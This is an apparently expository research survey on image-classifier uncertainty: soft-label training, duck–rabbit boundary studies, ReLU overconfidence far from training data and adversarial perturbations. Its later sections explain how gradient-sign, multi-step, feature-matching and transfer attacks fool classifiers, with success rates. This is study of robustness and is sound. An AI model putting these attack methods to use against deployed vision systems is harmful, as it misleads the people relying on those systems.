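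Part of the accuracy gain could come from correcting mistakes, since fifty answers can reveal that an image's original label was wrong. A corrected label would help even if it were a hard label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of softening them. They collected about six new judgements per image for samples of MNIST and of a synthetic collection in which each image blends two digits. People answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The most popular label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blended ones.

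The researchers then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and soft labels. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for LeNet, the most capable of the three.

| Test images | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, people agreed | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| MNIST, people disagreed | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Blended digits, people agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 |
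| Blended digits, people disagreed | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Relabelling accounts for most of the gain on blended digits that people agreed about, where a program had supplied the original labels. Soft labels still added some gain in every row, but they had a larger effect on the network's probabilities. Pavlovic and colleagues measured the gap between these probabilities and people's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. The divergence fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels on MNIST images that people disagreed about, but hardly changed on images they agreed about. The researchers caution that results from simple digits and small networks may not hold for natural photographs or large models.

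Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained a small classifier on an existing vision network's features for 1,103 natural images from CIFAR-10H, sampled to include many that people disagreed about. Accuracy was 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with hard labels, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Soft labels reduced the divergence between the classifier's predictions and people's answers from 0.60 to 0.41. They also raised the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and people's from 0.35 to 0.49, though the classifier's uncertainty about an image still often did not match people's. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on one of two language tasks and did not change it on the other.

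Singh and colleagues argue that where people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target. The argument is convincing for a question such as whether a request is polite. It is weaker for a blurred photograph of a cat, because the animal was in fact a cat and people's answers show only how well they could see it. Singh and colleagues also call such disagreement "epistemic", although ambiguity in the input is usually called aleatoric.

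Soft labels do little for unfamiliar inputs. The zebras were atypical "horses", so one of the available labels was still correct. In CIFAR-10H, people had to choose one of ten labels and could not answer "none of these". A network trained on such answers learns to give about 0.5 at (0, 0), but it learns nothing about (0, 5), because there are no images there for people to label.

### Where people and classifiers switch from duck to rabbit

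A set of pictures that changes gradually from one category to another makes it possible to measure where people and classifiers place the boundary. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made such a set with Stable Diffusion, an image generator guided by CLIP text embeddings. They mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

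t(α) = (1 − α) · t_duck + α · t_rabbit

Hu and colleagues made 300 pictures, using five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, six settings for how strongly the generator follows the text, and ten random starting points for each combination. They made these pictures without using the classifiers they were testing, unlike controversial stimuli, which are built so that two models confidently disagree.

Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and answered "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers also ran the pictures through eight ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to a vision transformer. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "rabbit" answers at each α. The value of α where the curve crosses 50% marks the boundary, and the slope there shows how abruptly the answers change.

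People's boundary lay between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on the generator setting. The eight classifiers' boundaries lay between 0.36 and 0.46, so they switched to "rabbit" at a lower proportion of rabbit than people did. Their curves were usually steeper too. At one typical setting, the slope was 6.4 for people and between 6.5 and 9.2 for the classifiers. AlexNet's curve was flatter than people's at three of the six settings. The slopes are less reliable than the boundaries because many of the published estimates lie outside their own 95% intervals. For example, one human slope is given as 6.20 with an interval from 4.39 to 5.89.

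The classifiers could recognise generated ducks and rabbits. Seven correctly labelled all 120 pictures made from a pure "duck" or pure "rabbit" prompt, and AlexNet missed one. In a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, most classifiers again leaned more towards "rabbit" than people did, but the shift was smaller, and AlexNet leaned towards "elephant".

An α of 0.5 is only the midpoint between two text embeddings, and the generator determines how the resulting picture looks. People's boundary therefore isn't correct just because it is close to 0.5. The comparison between people and classifiers is still valid, because both judged the same pictures.

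The choice of duck categories may also have contributed to the shift towards "rabbit". ImageNet has no general category for ducks or rabbits, so Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities of three rabbit categories and of two duck categories, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", then rescaled the two averages to add up to 1. A drake is a male duck and a merganser is an unusual-looking one, so a generated duck that resembles neither may get a low score for both. Averaging lowers the odds of "rabbit" by a third compared with adding the probabilities, so the unequal number of categories doesn't explain the shift.

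The rescaling also discards the other 995 categories. If a classifier gave a strange hybrid 98% "goose", 1.5% "hare" and almost nothing for either duck, the method would record a nearly certain "rabbit" classification. Many of the hybrids may be unfamiliar to the classifiers as well as ambiguous, and the ratio of two probabilities doesn't distinguish unfamiliarity from ambiguity. The classifiers' curves could also be steeper than people's for simple reasons. People tire, press the wrong key and differ from one another, which can flatten their curves, and larger logits would make a classifier's curve steeper without any change in its features.

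### How training stretches feature space near a boundary

People find it easier to tell apart two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary than two equally different stimuli within one category. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Neural networks trained to classify show a similar effect in their features, and *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) explains why training should produce it.

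They prove that minimising the average cross-entropy also maximises the information that the features before the last layer carry about the category. Their analysis allows for some noise in the features. Noise does little harm deep inside a category, where a small shift in position leaves the label unchanged, but it can change the label near a boundary. A network with many features therefore does best if it spreads inputs out near boundaries and packs them together elsewhere.

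The amount of stretching should follow a quantity called the categorical Fisher information, which measures how quickly the category probabilities change as the input changes. Along a single dimension x, it is

F(x) = Σₖ (dP(k | x)/dx)² / P(k | x)

In the two-mean example, F is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "dog". It is 1 at the boundary, 0.42 at the dog mean and 0.0013 at x = 4. Distances in feature space grow with the square root of F. If the features followed the theory exactly, a small step at the boundary would move them about 1.5 times as far as the same step at the dog mean, and 27 times as far as at x = 4.

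In the two-mean example, where both categories vary equally, the stretching is greatest exactly at the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that the peak can also lie away from the boundary. If one category varies more than the other, the evidence changes faster on one side of the boundary, and the peak shifts slightly to that side.

In their earlier experiments, this geometry developed gradually from layer to layer. In the 2025 paper, they tested the theory on artificial data and handwritten digits. The compression within categories is a milder form of neural collapse. People show categorical perception too, so it doesn't by itself explain why the classifiers in the duck–rabbit study had steeper curves. The theory applies only to inputs the data distribution can produce, so it doesn't predict what a network does with unfamiliar ones.

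### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes arbitrarily confident far from the data. ReLU, a common nonlinear step, sets negative values to zero. A network built from ReLU steps and weighted sums divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

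The proof follows an input x as it moves away from the origin through the points αx, with α growing. The regions are convex, so this path can't leave a region and later return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of two categories k and l is

zₖ − zₗ = α (vₖ − vₗ) · x + (aₖ − aₗ)

where vₖ and aₖ are the weights and constant for category k in that last region. The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed. If one category has the largest vₖ · x, its lead over all the others grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. The proof requires that no two categories have identical weights in the region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

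The result holds for almost every direction. One exception in the two-mean example is the line through (0, 5), where the two logits stay equal and the probability remains 0.5 at any distance. A tiny shift to (0.01, 5) breaks the tie. Multiplying that input by 350 gives (3.5, 1750), where the probability of "dog" is 99.9%.

Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the input has to be farther from the training data to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) over stored training examples xᵢ. Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each of K categories gets a probability close to 1/K.

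Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the idea on random noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they typically had to multiply the pixel values of a noise image by about 8 to reach 99.9% confidence. When they clipped the scaled images back to the valid range, the network still classified 99.9% of them with more than 95% confidence. Other researchers have searched for fooling images, which are meaningless pictures that classifiers label with high confidence.

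Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the image that the network classified with the highest confidence, and trained the network to give every class equal probability on that image. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
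|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Photographs from 100 other categories | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

With ordinary training, the network was somewhat less confident on average about unfamiliar images, but their confidence scores overlapped heavily with those of familiar ones. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. A similar network trained on handwritten digits was much better at distinguishing noise and grey photographs from digits, so low confidence can be a useful warning when unfamiliar images look very different from the training data.

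Training with noise greatly reduced the network's confidence on noise and house numbers without harming accuracy. It did not change confidence on photographs from the 100 other categories, which look much more like CIFAR-10 images than noise does. The theorem still applies to the retrained network, and multiplying a noise image by about 45 was typically enough to bring confidence back to 99.9%.

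## How a small perturbation moves an input into another category

Hein and colleagues produced high-confidence predictions by moving inputs far from the training data. An adversarial perturbation can produce the same confidence with a change too small for people to notice. The effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier with no hidden layers, where each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values.

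### The distance to a linear boundary

Suppose the classifier prefers one category to its closest rival by a lead of

g(x) = w · x + b

For an input x, one category's lead over another is w · x + b, where w is the difference between their weight vectors and b is the difference between their biases. This lead equals the log-odds between the two categories, and the boundary is where it is zero. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the lead by w · δ.

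In straight-line distance, the quickest way to the boundary is directly against w. A move of length r in that direction lowers the lead by r‖w‖₂, so the distance from x to the boundary is

g(x) / ‖w‖₂

Under an L∞ budget, the best change is the single step of the fast gradient sign method. For a linear classifier, it changes each pixel value i by δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ), which lowers the lead by ε|wᵢ|. Adding these up gives the largest possible reduction:

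ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.03 and ε is 8/255, the absolute weights sum to 92.2, and the perturbation can lower the log-odds of the original category by about 2.9. An image that starts with log-odds of 2, or 88% confidence, can therefore fall to −0.9, or 29%.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each value moves by 8/255 up or down at random, most of the 3,072 contributions cancel out. The typical change in the lead is 8/255 × 0.03 × √3,072, or about 0.05. A random change would typically have to move each value by 1.2, more than the full brightness range, to change the lead by 2.

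Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the norm used to limit it. The boundary in this example is 1.2 units away in straight-line (L2) distance. The usual L2 budget is 128/255, or about 0.5, which would let an attacker lower the lead by only 0.8. The image is therefore safe under that budget but vulnerable under the L∞ budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this calculation to argue that adversarial examples come mainly from linear behaviour in spaces with many dimensions. If the weights have average magnitude m and there are n pixel values, the largest change is εmn, which grows with n even though no single value changes by more than ε. This assumes that m stays the same as n grows. If ‖w‖₂ stays the same instead, the largest change grows with √n. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 times as many values as a 32 by 32 one, so the largest change would be seven times as large, at about 20.

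"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares the effect of a small perturbation to accidental steganography, or hiding a message in a picture. A linear classifier responds only to the part of an image that lines up with its weight vector w, however large the rest of the image is, so a faint pattern that lines up with w can outweigh everything a person notices. The paper also reports a test on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel value by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The added pattern did not look to people like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

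### Why attacks on deep networks take several steps

The same calculation applies within each flat-sided region of a ReLU network, with the gradient of the lead in place of w. But a perturbation can move the input into a neighbouring region where the gradient is different. Suppose that raising one pixel value lowers the lead at a rate of 50 per unit for the first 0.01 and then raises it at the same rate. A single step of 0.03 lowers the lead by 0.5 and then raises it by 1, leaving it 0.5 higher than before. An attack that took smaller steps and recomputed the gradient after each one would turn back near 0.01 and keep most of the reduction.

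Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared single-step and ten-step attacks on 1,000 photographs, with an L∞ limit of 16/255 on the perturbation. The single step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the photographs, while ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

Deep networks can be close to linear over fairly long distances in input space. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a handwritten 4 by varying amounts ε along the direction of the single-step attack and recorded the ten logits. The logits were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Adversarial images therefore fill broad regions along such directions rather than tiny isolated pockets.

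### Where an attack takes the features

A changed label shows only that the input has crossed a boundary. Su and colleagues examined where the attack moves an input's features. They trained a VGG11 and a ResNet18 for 400 passes, long enough for neural collapse. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 categories, and ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet categories. Their main attack was the ten-step PGD described earlier, shortened to five steps for the larger ImageNette images. As a control, they added random noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack's budget of 8/255.

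They measured the spread within categories relative to the spread between class means, the lengths and angles of the means, and how well the means lined up with the weight vectors. They also compared the means of attacked images with the means of clean ones through the average angle

(1/K) · Σₖ arccos(uₖ · u′ₖ)

where uₖ is the direction from the overall average to the clean mean of category k, and u′ₖ is the corresponding direction for attacked images.

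Random noise barely disturbed the collapsed pattern. After untargeted attacks, the pattern disappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the images by their true labels, because images from one category had scattered to several wrong ones. But when they grouped the images by the labels the network now gave them, the average of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean for that label. They call this "cluster leaping". The attacks could instead have left the features pointing towards no particular category, because an untargeted attack only lowers the probability of the correct one.

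They then used targeted attacks to push the images of each category towards the next category on the list, and those of the last category towards the first. Every attack succeeded. The mean features of the attacked images were again equally spaced in angle and lined up closely with the clean means of their target categories. However, they differed in length from the clean means, and the features of individual attacked images were more scattered around their means than those of clean training images.

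The geometry of a collapsed network suggests why. To raise the probability of a target category t, an attack pushes the features in the direction

wₜ − Σₖ pₖ wₖ

At first, nearly all the probability belongs to the original category s, so the push on the features is close to wₜ − wₛ. In a collapsed network, the weight vectors are scaled copies of the centred class means, so this push points from the old mean to the new one. When the original category is no more probable than the other wrong ones, the push points along wₜ, because the weight vectors sum to zero. Further steps can then lengthen the feature vector without turning it, which would explain a good match in direction but a poor one in length. However, an attack changes pixels, and the earlier layers may prevent the features from following this path exactly.

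### Collapse in adversarially trained networks

According to Su and colleagues, the original work on neural collapse claimed that collapse helps networks resist attacks. But targeted attacks succeeded on every image in their ordinarily trained networks, which had collapsed, so collapse alone doesn't make a network robust.

They also trained networks adversarially until the networks correctly labelled every training image, clean or attacked. The features of both kinds of image collapsed, though less tightly for the attacked images. The clean and attacked class means formed the same arrangement, with almost no angle between corresponding means. In these networks, the attacks moved features within the correct cluster but not to another, and a nearest-mean rule labelled the attacked training images correctly.

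During this training, the angle between the two sets of means first grew and then shrank. Su and colleagues think that attacks have little to disrupt at the start, when the network hasn't yet formed clear clusters. As clusters appear, attacks begin to move images between them, until the network learns to resist them.

These matching arrangements did not extend to new images. The adversarially trained networks labelled fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, and the features of those images did not form the regular pattern. Training for so long also caused robust overfitting, in which a network gets better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting them on new ones.

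A network can be robust without collapsing. TRADES, another method of robust training, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's probabilities for an image differ from those for its attacked version. Su and colleagues drove both the ordinary loss and the penalty close to zero, but the spread within categories remained about ten times larger than after adversarial training, and the class means did not become equally spaced.

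### Early layers

An attack that moves the final features to another category may leave the early features almost unchanged. Su and colleagues computed class means at every layer of their ordinarily trained networks and classified images at each layer by the nearest mean. The full network misclassified every attacked CIFAR-10 image, but the classifiers built on early layers were right about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The result was similar for training and test images, and the attacked images were about as tightly clustered at these layers as the clean ones.

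The early features therefore still contain information about the original category that the later layers override. An early-layer classifier might still be a poor defence, because the attacks were designed to change the network's final output. An attacker who knew about it could follow the gradient of its distances instead, so the 40% is best read as an upper limit on the early-layer classifier's accuracy against such an attacker.

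Early-layer classifiers did better in the ordinary networks than in the adversarially trained ones. Su and colleagues warn that the two results are not directly comparable, because each network faced attacks made for its own final output. The difference therefore does not establish that adversarial training makes early layers more fragile.

### Adversarial inputs and borderline inputs

People recognize the altered panda without hesitation and find it as typical of its category as it was before the change, even though an adversarial input lies close to a decision boundary in pixel space. This distinguishes it from a borderline case, which makes people hesitate or disagree.

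An attack can also move an input well past the network's category boundary. The smallest change that alters the label leaves the input almost on the boundary, with nearly equal probabilities for the two categories. In the linear example, that change is 5.5/255 per pixel value, and a change of 8/255 raises the new category's probability to 71%. In a deep network, the difference between the two categories' scores can change much faster. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the attacked images ended up near the direction of the new category's mean, so by that measure an attacked image can be a central member of the new category.

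A rule that rejects inputs with probabilities near 50% would therefore miss many adversarial inputs. Measuring distance from the nearest class mean can reveal some unfamiliar inputs, but it also fails if the input's features are close to the wrong class's mean. More information about how people disagree would not directly help either, because people agree about these images and the network clearly assigns them to a different category.

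### Copying the features of another image

An attack can aim at a position in feature space without using labels at all. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with a source image x_s and a guide image x_g from another category. They searched for an image x that looks like the source but has the features of the guide:

minimise ‖h(x) − h(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x − x_s‖∞ < δ

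Here h can be the features at any layer, and δ is the limit on how much each pixel can change, usually 10/255. One test used 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and the second-to-last layer of CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet. CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label. Several other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. The researchers could not see the guide in any of the altered images.

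The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour in feature space, closer than other images in the guide's category typically are to their own nearest neighbours. In CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs. The researchers also fitted a normal distribution to the features of natural images around each guide, and the altered images fit it about as well as other nearby natural images did.

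Images from Szegedy and colleagues' attack, which targets only a label, failed these tests. Their features fit poorly with those of the natural images around them. They also kept more of the source image's features. Of the second-to-last-layer features active for either the source or the attacked image, 39% were active for both, compared with 12% after feature matching.

This seems to conflict with cluster leaping, since Su and colleagues' attacks also aimed at labels. But Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would alter the label, and such a search tends to stop just past the boundary. Su and colleagues instead ran PGD with a fixed budget on networks trained to collapse. They also compared averages over many images, whereas Sabour and colleagues tested individual images. Whether an adversarial input is a central member of its new category therefore depends on the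 attack, the network, and how centrality is measured.

Sabour and colleagues tested whether linearity could explain feature matching by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the source image and searching again. The resulting images all stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide, while searching with the full network cut that distance to half or less at all but the earliest layers tested. The sum over pixels explains how small changes can add up, but these attacks also depend on how the gradient changes during the search.

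The attack was repeated on untrained networks with random weights. The table shows how much of the original distance between source and guide remained when each pixel could change by at most 10/255.

| Weights of the network | Second convolutional layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 66% | 12% |
| Random, orthonormal | 78% | 12% |
| Random, ordinary | 81% | 26% |

An attacker can make one image's features resemble another's even in an untrained network, which has no learned categories. The network's many-layered design therefore seems to explain part of the vulnerability. The table also shows that an attack aimed at an early layer of the trained network removed about a third of the distance. That might be enough to change the label a nearest-mean classifier assigns at that layer, because class means at early layers are close together compared with the spread around them.

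The method did not always work on small images or handwritten characters, where the researchers sometimes had to allow changes large enough to make the guide visible. It also often failed at the second-to-last layer of a network retrained to recognise photographic styles.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar method that accepts any feature vector as its target, so an attacker could aim directly at a class mean without a guide image.

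### Perturbations that transfer between networks

The attacks described so far all use the gradients of the network they target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the victim. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, distinguishes transfer between network designs, between tasks such as classification and object detection, and between networks trained on different datasets. Researchers usually measure transfer by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial images that the victim gets wrong.

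A perturbation made for one network can also fool others, which suggests that it is not just an accident of one network's boundaries. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this happens because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights also lines up with another's. They made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, matched the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. The higher figure for the linear model fits their explanation, but they acknowledged that linear behaviour does not explain every shared mistake.

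The account has not held up well for larger networks. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that later researchers found it wrong for models trained on ImageNet. Another explanation is that networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features, which are patterns that are predictive but fragile.

Wang and colleagues show how much transfer depends on the attack. They computed perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks, including the vision transformer ViT. The table shows how often each network gave a wrong label.

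| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

Ten plain gradient steps fool ResNet-50 almost every time, but the resulting perturbations transfer to other networks less often than those from a single step. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the surrogate, here ResNet-50, because the extra steps exploit details of its decision boundaries that other networks don't share. Momentum, which combines each new gradient with earlier ones, partly corrects this. OPS, a recent attack, computes gradients under many random transformations and perturbations, so it tends to find changes that don't depend on one network's exact details. Its success on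 ViT shows that a low transfer rate for a simple attack is weak evidence that two networks have different vulnerabilities.

Getting other networks to assign a particular wrong label is harder than getting them to misclassify an image. The targeted attack SU succeeded on every image with ResNet-50, but on only 6.2% with VGG-16 and 0.9% with ViT. L2T, the best method in the same comparison, reached 80.5% with VGG-16 and 41.5% with ViT. Sabour and colleagues found a similar difference with feature matching, which alters an image so that its internal features match those of a guide image. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but they usually did not assign the guide's label. An altered image can therefore leave its category on many networks without moving close to the same wrong prototype on all of them.

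Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues tested attacks under the same conditions and found that several newer ones did no better than older ones. Their averages also include ResNet-50 itself. Without it, the success rate falls from 30.3% to 28.7% for the single-step attack and from 27.7% to 21.7% for ten plain steps. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that questionable assumptions in earlier studies can exaggerate transfer. It proposes giving the victim the adversarial image without further adjustment and changing only one component of the system at a time.

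An attacker also can't know from a high average success rate which images will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial image would fool an unseen network. This matters most when a failed attempt could have serious consequences for the attacker, for instance by revealing the attack.

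## Why category boundaries lie so close to ordinary inputs

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why training puts a boundary so close to ordinary photographs: boundaries that tilt towards the data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, a reliance on fragile patterns, and interference between features that share too few dimensions. Small changes to many pixel values can also add up, and the resulting perturbations often fool several networks, but neither fact explains why the boundary is so close.

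Szegedy and colleagues suggested that misclassified images lie in tiny pockets throughout image space, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. This would explain how a network can be highly accurate and still make errors on images very close to ordinary ones, but it doesn't explain why a trained network would have such pockets.

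### Boundaries that lean towards the data

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) offers an explanation that works even for a flat boundary. It assumes that photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, and that a boundary can lean far without mislabelling many photographs if it leans in directions where they barely vary. A boundary that leans far enough passes very close to the photographs.

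Suppose the dog mean is at (1, 0) and the cat mean at (−1, 0), and within each category the first feature has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the second only 0.001. The nearest-mean boundary runs midway between the means, 1 unit from each. Another classifier scores animals by the first feature plus 20 times the second. Its boundary is tilted 87 degrees from the nearest-mean boundary and passes within 0.05 of the dog mean. Both classifiers mislabel about 0.04% of animals, because the second feature is almost constant. But an attacker can move an input from the dog mean across the tilted boundary by changing the second feature by about 0.05. That change is 50 standard deviations, so the altered input resembles neither dogs nor cats.

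Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class means. If the data are normally distributed, with variance v in the direction of the tilt and V in the direction the boundary originally faced, tilting the boundary from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes the labels of this share of inputs:

share = (1/π) · [ arctan(√(v/V) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v/V) · tan θ₁) ]

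If v is a millionth of V, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the inputs.

The formula shows that a lean reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin attribute the lean to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training data. They made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, and an attack on it had to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which a person would also count as a change of class. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With a penalty on large weights, the classifier's angle was about 3 degrees. Without the penalty, it fitted every noise image, its angle rose to 87 degrees, and a barely visible change could fool it.

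The same pattern appeared with handwritten 3s and 7s. As the penalty weakened, the angle rose from 4 to 83 degrees. The error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate penalty, so some of the lean was useful and the rest was overfitting.

These experiments used linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that deep networks have a curved equivalent. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. In a collapsed network, the last layer already labels inputs by the nearest class mean, so it has no tilt in feature space, yet targeted attacks still succeed. Any tilt in such a network must therefore come from how earlier layers turn pixels into features.

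Tilting also cannot explain every adversarial example. A tilted boundary makes a classifier vulnerable mainly outside the range of natural images, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites work by Stutz and colleagues, who found adversarial examples inside that range in 2019. Tilting could still explain the examples outside it.

### Errors in high-dimensional spaces

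A second explanation depends on the data's distribution and does not assume that training has gone wrong. Some high-dimensional distributions have a property called concentration of measure, which means that any set of inputs containing even a small share of the data lies close to almost all the rest. If a classifier gets that small share wrong, nearly every input is close to one it misclassifies.

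Suppose each input is a list of 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier mislabels 1% of inputs. A standard theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, then gives a minimum for the share of inputs that lie within a distance r of an error:

share within r ≥ Φ(r − 2.33)

If inputs have about 3,000 independent standard normal coordinates and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. Two random inputs are typically about 78 apart, so changing an input by 6% of that distance is enough to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the 4.65 bound only to 7.1.

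The argument applies only if the classifier makes some errors and the data vary in many independent directions. Every practical image classifier makes some errors, but natural images may not vary in enough independent directions, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If the same total variation were confined to 30 directions, two random images would still be about 78 apart, but the theorem would guarantee only that 99% of inputs have an error within a distance of 47, which is 60% of the distance to another random image. A classifier could then be robust to small changes, although training might not find one.

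Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of pixel count by enlarging handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. This increased the number of pixels about fiftyfold, but the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked no fainter. The result is evidence against pixel count alone as the reason boundaries lie so close to ordinary inputs. The number of independent ways in which images vary could still have an effect, because enlarging an image by interpolation barely increases that number.

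Moderately robust classifiers are more direct evidence that geometry is not the whole explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) report that an adversarially trained network labelled 70.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, while an ordinary network scored 0%. Both networks classified the same images, with the same dimensions, so geometry alone does not explain the ordinary network's complete failure. Geometry might still limit how accurate any classifier can be against attacks with a larger budget.

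*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the geometric argument to targeted attacks and reports experimental evidence that input dimension matters. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* attributes the problem to the network instead of the data. It argues that the set of inputs a network perceives as one category has too many dimensions, and that removing adversarial examples might require reducing them. This explanation allows for robust classifiers, since training can change what a network perceives.

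### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues argue that an ordinary network is vulnerable partly because it has learned something true about its data. They use "feature" for any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

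It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change:

average of [ min y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. If photographs of cats contain a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack, a network will use the texture as well as visible features such as the ears.

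A small change to the earlier example of the leaning boundary produces a case of this kind. Suppose the dog mean is at (1, 0.003) and the cat mean is at (−1, −0.003), with the same standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.001. The second feature now separates the categories by six standard deviations. The best linear rule relies heavily on it, which lowers the error rate from 0.04% to about 0.0004%. But the boundary is now only 0.007 from the dog mean. An attack that moves a dog across it gives the dog a second-feature value close to an ordinary cat's, whereas in the first version the altered value was unlike any in the data.

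Ilyas and colleagues used this difference to test their account. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a target category, then relabelled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. If the changes exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

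They did this with CIFAR-10 and with Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet categories into nine broad groups such as "dog" and "insect". In one version, they chose each target category at random. In the other, the target was always the next category on the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
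| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the next category as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

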